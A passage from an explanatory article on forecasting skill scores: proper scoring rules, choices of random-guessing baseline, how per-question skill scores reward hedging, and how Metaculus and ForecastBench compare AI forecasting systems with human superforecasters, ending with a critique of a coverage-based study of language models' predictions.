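Their method requires the expected error of every forecast to be positive. Absolute and squared errors meet this condition unless a forecaster is always exactly right. The logarithmic score does not meet it when forecasts are probability densities for a continuous quantity such as temperature. This score is minus the logarithm of the density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is negative when that density is above 1. Lower scores are better, so if a forecaster scores −2 and the baseline scores −1, the forecaster did better. But the skill score is 1 − (−2)/(−1) = −1, the same as if the forecaster had twice the baseline's error. Forecasters can still calculate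 an interval for the difference between two logarithmic scores.

### Intervals for Standardised Accuracy

Researchers can calculate an interval for SA by resampling projects and recalculating both the model's MAE and the MAE of guessing each time. Keeping the guessing MAE fixed would ignore the uncertainty from a few unusually large projects in the data.

Resampling lowers the score because a resample usually contains some projects more than once, and guessing one copy from another gives an error of zero. For *n* projects, this reduces the average guessing error by a fraction 1/*n*, the same amount as allowing a project to be guessed from itself. With 16 projects the reduction is about 6%, so the resampled scores of a model with an SA of 50% would centre on roughly 47%. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out pairs of copies when they calculate the guessing error.

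Comparing many methods, like comparing many lead times, requires wider intervals. A Bonferroni band would make each 90% interval about 1.8 times as wide for the 40 variants of estimation by analogy that Azzeh and colleagues tried on the Desharnais data. In the simulations by Pohle and colleagues, Bonferroni bands worked well with 100 independent observations and up to 24 skill scores. Many software data sets have fewer than 20 projects, so their intervals would be rough as well as wide. Tasks from the same team and month are probably not independent, so researchers who have the dates should resample the tasks in blocks.

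## Skill scores for probability forecasts by people and AI systems

Many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain. If an outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a probability forecast has an absolute error and an SA. But both measures reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs.

### Why absolute error fails

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% misses by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't, so the expected absolute error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 100% misses by 0 if the event happens and by 1 if it doesn't, so the expected absolute error is only 0.30. The forecaster can therefore expect a lower error by claiming to be certain than by reporting their actual belief.

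Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the general formula for expected absolute error, which is *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*) for a belief *p* and a forecast *f*. This is a straight line in *f*, so forecasting 0% minimizes it for beliefs below one half, and forecasting 100% minimizes it for beliefs above one half. The best forecasts are extreme because absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which for a yes-or-no outcome is 0 or 1 unless both are equally likely.

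The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, shows the same problem with a die. If forecasters are scored by the probability they gave to what happened, which is 1 minus the absolute error, then forecasting a 5% chance of rolling a six earns 0.80 on average, while the honest forecast of 17% earns only 0.72.

### Proper scoring rules

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

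The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, is strictly proper. For a belief *p* and a forecast *f*, its expected value is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second term is zero when the forecast equals the belief and positive otherwise. The logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. The table compares the measures for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%.

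| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

The two proper scores differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. The squared error of one forecast can't exceed 1, but the log score has no lower limit. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 log points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

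### Several kinds of random guessing

The Brier skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the baseline's. "Random guessing" could mean several things here, and they differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose that 20% of events happen and a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.12:

| Baseline | Brier score of the baseline | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no by coin toss | 0.50 | 76% |
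| A probability drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 64% |
| The outcome of another event, as in SA | 0.32 | 62.5% |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 52% |
| Always the base rate, 20% | 0.16 | 25% |

A coin toss is wrong half the time, and each wrong answer adds a full point of error. With squared errors, SA-style guesses always have exactly twice the error of forecasting the base rate.

Three of the baselines (the coin toss, the random probability and the constant 50%) have the same expected error however common the event is, so they are very easy to beat when the event is rare. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% has a Brier score of about 0.02 and a skill score of 92% against the constant 50%, without knowing anything about individual cases.

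The base rate is a better baseline than a constant 50% when forecasters know it. Forecasters know how often it rains, but the base rate is much less clear for a question such as whether two particular governments will sign a treaty by June. A constant 50% has the advantage of not requiring a judgement about which past events are comparable.

### When a skill score rewards hedging

Dividing by a baseline's error can make a proper score improper, but not if that error is a fixed number. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so dividing by it only changes the scale, and forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The same is true of a base-rate error that an evaluator calculated from earlier data.

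The trouble starts when the baseline's error depends on the outcomes that the evaluator is scoring. Suppose the baseline always says 20%. Its squared error is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. If the evaluator calculates a skill score for each question separately, the forecaster's squared error therefore counts 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes 50% can expect these results:

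| Forecast | Skill if the event happens | Skill if it doesn't | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 61% | −525% | −232% |
| 20% (copying the baseline) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | −38% | 91% | 26% |

The best forecast is 1/17, or about 6%, although the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not.

Pooling the questions removes most of this incentive. If the evaluator sums the squared errors over all questions before dividing, a forecaster who believes 50% for each of ten independent questions does best by forecasting 45%. With 100 questions, the best forecast is 49.6%. This agrees with Murphy's 1973 finding that skill scores for individual forecasts can encourage considerable hedging, while those for a whole collection encourage only a little and are approximately strictly proper for collections of about 100 or more forecasts.

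An evaluator can also subtract the baseline's score instead of dividing by it. Forecasters' own forecasts don't change the baseline's score, so subtracting it doesn't affect which forecast is best. However, the result is no longer a share of the baseline's error.

### Easy and hard questions

Skill scores are meant to account for some weather being easier to forecast, as JWGFVR notes. But a random-guessing baseline can't do this for questions about world events, because its error is the same on easy and hard questions.

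Suppose forecaster A answers only questions where the event has a 5% or 95% chance, and forecaster B answers only questions where the chance is 40% or 60%. Both know the exact probabilities, so neither could forecast any better.

| | Expected Brier score | Skill against always 50% | Average score of others on the same questions | Improvement on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.0475 | 81% | 0.06 | 0.0125 |
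| Forecaster B | 0.24 | 4% | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The chance baseline makes A look far more skilful than B. If half the events in each set happen, using the base rate instead wouldn't help, because it is also 50%. B comes out ahead when each forecaster is compared with other people on the same questions, using the made-up averages in the table.

*An IRT forecasting model* notes that a forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events the forecaster chose. It proposes item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and question difficulty together. Forecasting platforms use simpler corrections.

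### Metaculus

Metaculus reports two scores based on the log score, with different zero points. For a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score is

$$100 \times \frac{\ln p - \ln 0.5}{0 - \ln 0.5}$$

where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome. This is the general skill score, with always 50% as the baseline and a perfect log score of 0. It remains proper because the baseline's score is fixed. Someone who believes 80% expects 28 points from saying so, 21 from saying 90% and −34 from saying 99%.

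Metaculus says this baseline is "pretty easy to beat", so even difficult questions often give solidly positive scores. Its leaderboard adds up Baseline scores over many questions, which rewards people for answering a lot of them. A high total may therefore reflect the number of questions answered, or a preference for easy ones, as well as accuracy.

The Peer score instead measures the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. If three people give 60%, 80% and 90% to an event that happens, their Peer scores are −34.7, 8.5 and 26.2, which add up to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels in the subtraction. But the zero point depends on the other forecasters, so the same forecasts score higher against weak forecasters than against strong ones.

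Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores and counts a skipped question as zero. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots, one bot had an average score good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of 297 questions. Prizes depend on the square of the sum. Squaring can reward a gamble in a tournament with few questions, but Metaculus considers the method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

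The same tournament series compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. Zero means that the two teams did equally well, a far stricter standard than chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores for six seasons:

| Season | Bot team against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
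| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If these scores follow the Peer formula, a score of −20 on a yes-or-no question is like giving 65% to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 80%, and a score of −0.26 is like giving it 79.8%. The summer difference was far from significant (p = 0.935), and the spring score had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The spring interval rules out a gap like that of 2025 for that season, but neither result proves that the teams are equal.

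The average also doesn't show how often each team won or by how much. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In the summer, professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten. The bot team's score also depends on which bots are included, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place in another Metaculus competition, the Summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

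### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. It has a new set of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices and Wikipedia pages.

The entrants have answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a correction for question difficulty. For questions from the platforms, the correction uses the error of the platform's own probability (the market price). For the generated questions, a statistical model jointly estimates each forecaster's accuracy and each question's difficulty.

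The organisers tested this correction on simulated forecasters whose true ranking they knew. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that the adjusted Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for the Brier skill score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

Dominus also points out that the adjustment makes the market price the zero point on platform questions. On 57 such questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market price had 0.1003. The superforecasters' skill is 67% against a constant forecast of 50%, but only 17% against the market price. The market price has a skill of 60% against the constant forecast, so anyone could get most of the 67% by copying the market price.

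Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this price as the one forecasters were shown, but the test uses the price from about ten days later, when forecasts were due. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so some of the 442 may have been as accurate as the price they saw.

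Subtracting the market's error corrects fully for difficulty only if a forecaster's advantage or disadvantage is the same on all questions. Dominus found that the average entrant compares best with the market when the price is near 50%. That entrant's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. An entrant could therefore gain from a favourable mix of questions even after the adjustment, though the superforecasters' mix changed their expected score by only 0.0006.

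#### The Brier Index

The ForecastBench leaderboard doesn't show these differences directly. It adds the average difficulty back to each adjusted score and converts the result into the Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and someone who always says 50% gets 50% before any adjustment for difficulty. The index is in effect a skill score based on root mean square error. Its baseline is a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong, which is much weaker than chance, so an index of 70% means something quite different from a skill score of 70% measured against chance.

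Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it preserves the order of Brier scores. A reader objected that for a single question it is 1 minus the absolute error, which isn't strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, accepted the correction and said the ranking was unaffected. The incentive to exaggerate should be tiny over hundreds of questions, because the average Brier score then varies little and its square root is nearly linear over that small range.

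Adding back the average difficulty means that a forecaster's index can change without any new forecasts. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on platform questions. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6 because the average question in the pool had become harder. They had made no new forecasts, and their adjusted score was the same. Index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day, so adjusted scores are better for comparisons across dates.

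#### The 2026 comparison

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on platform questions. On generated questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

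The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment to connect different sets of questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that each statistical step adds uncertainty, and that with new AI entries every two weeks, one will eventually score high by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but both objections are sound. A new round with superforecasters, which the institute planned for autumn 2026, would answer the first objection. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence of near-parity because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

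### Predicting how well algorithms perform

A random baseline can also be too hard to beat if the accuracy measure favours it. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight language models to predict the performance of four causal discovery algorithms, which are designed to infer from data which variables influence others. Each model gave a range for every algorithm on four performance measures and 13 data sets, or 208 ranges in total. The true value of each measure was its average over 100 runs of the algorithm.

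The study scored the models by coverage, the share of ranges that contained the true value. For its random baseline, it drew ranges from all the values each measure could take.

| Forecaster | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.4% |
| Random ranges | 36.5% |
| Simple rule based on earlier studies | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4% |
| The other six models | 5.8% to 14.9% |

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the models were worse than random guessing. This is true when they are judged by coverage, but coverage does not penalize wide intervals. Three of the performance measures run from 0 to 1, so a forecaster who always answered "0 to 1" would have perfect coverage on them without knowing anything.

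The random ranges benefit from being wider than the models' ranges. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are 0.33 apart on average, whereas the models' ranges averaged about 0.16 to 0.22 wide on the two data sets for which the study gives details. A randomly placed range 0.18 wide would contain a true value near the middle of the scale about 22% of the time. Seven models would probably still do worse than random ranges as narrow as their own, but by much less.

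The interval score is a fairer measure, because it penalizes both width and misses. For ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses that value, and lower is better. The table shows this score for the models' average range in two cases from a small data set called Asia.

| | F1 score of the PC algorithm | Precision of the NOTEARS algorithm |
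|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.588 | 0.246 |
| Models' average range | 0.664 to 0.831 | 0.567 to 0.773 |
| Chance that a random range contains the true value | 48% | 37% |
| Interval score of the models' range | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Expected interval score of a random range | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Interval score of "0 to 1" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Coverage counts the models' range as a failure in both cases. The interval score distinguishes a near miss, which scores better than a random range, from a bad miss. Both ranges score worse than the range "0 to 1", so they were much too narrow given the information the models had.

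The models' overconfidence is better evidence against them than their worse-than-random scores. One of the study's three prompts asked for ranges that capture 95% of typical outcomes, and such ranges should nearly always contain the average. The models' ranges contained it only 15.9% of the time overall. However, the study averaged the ranges from all three prompts, and the other two didn't ask for a particular confidence level.

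Claude's lead over the random baseline was too small to be meaningful, as Venkatesh and colleagues note. They attribute Claude's result to memorised benchmark figures, but Claude had higher coverage on newly made data sets (47%) than on well-known ones (36%). They point to one algorithm, LiNGAM, on which Claude did worse on the new data, but that comparison includes only 16 ranges on new data, five of which contained the true value. Claude's ranges were also about four times as wide on the new data sets, partly because larger networks allow more errors, and the extra width could explain the higher coverage without any memorisation.
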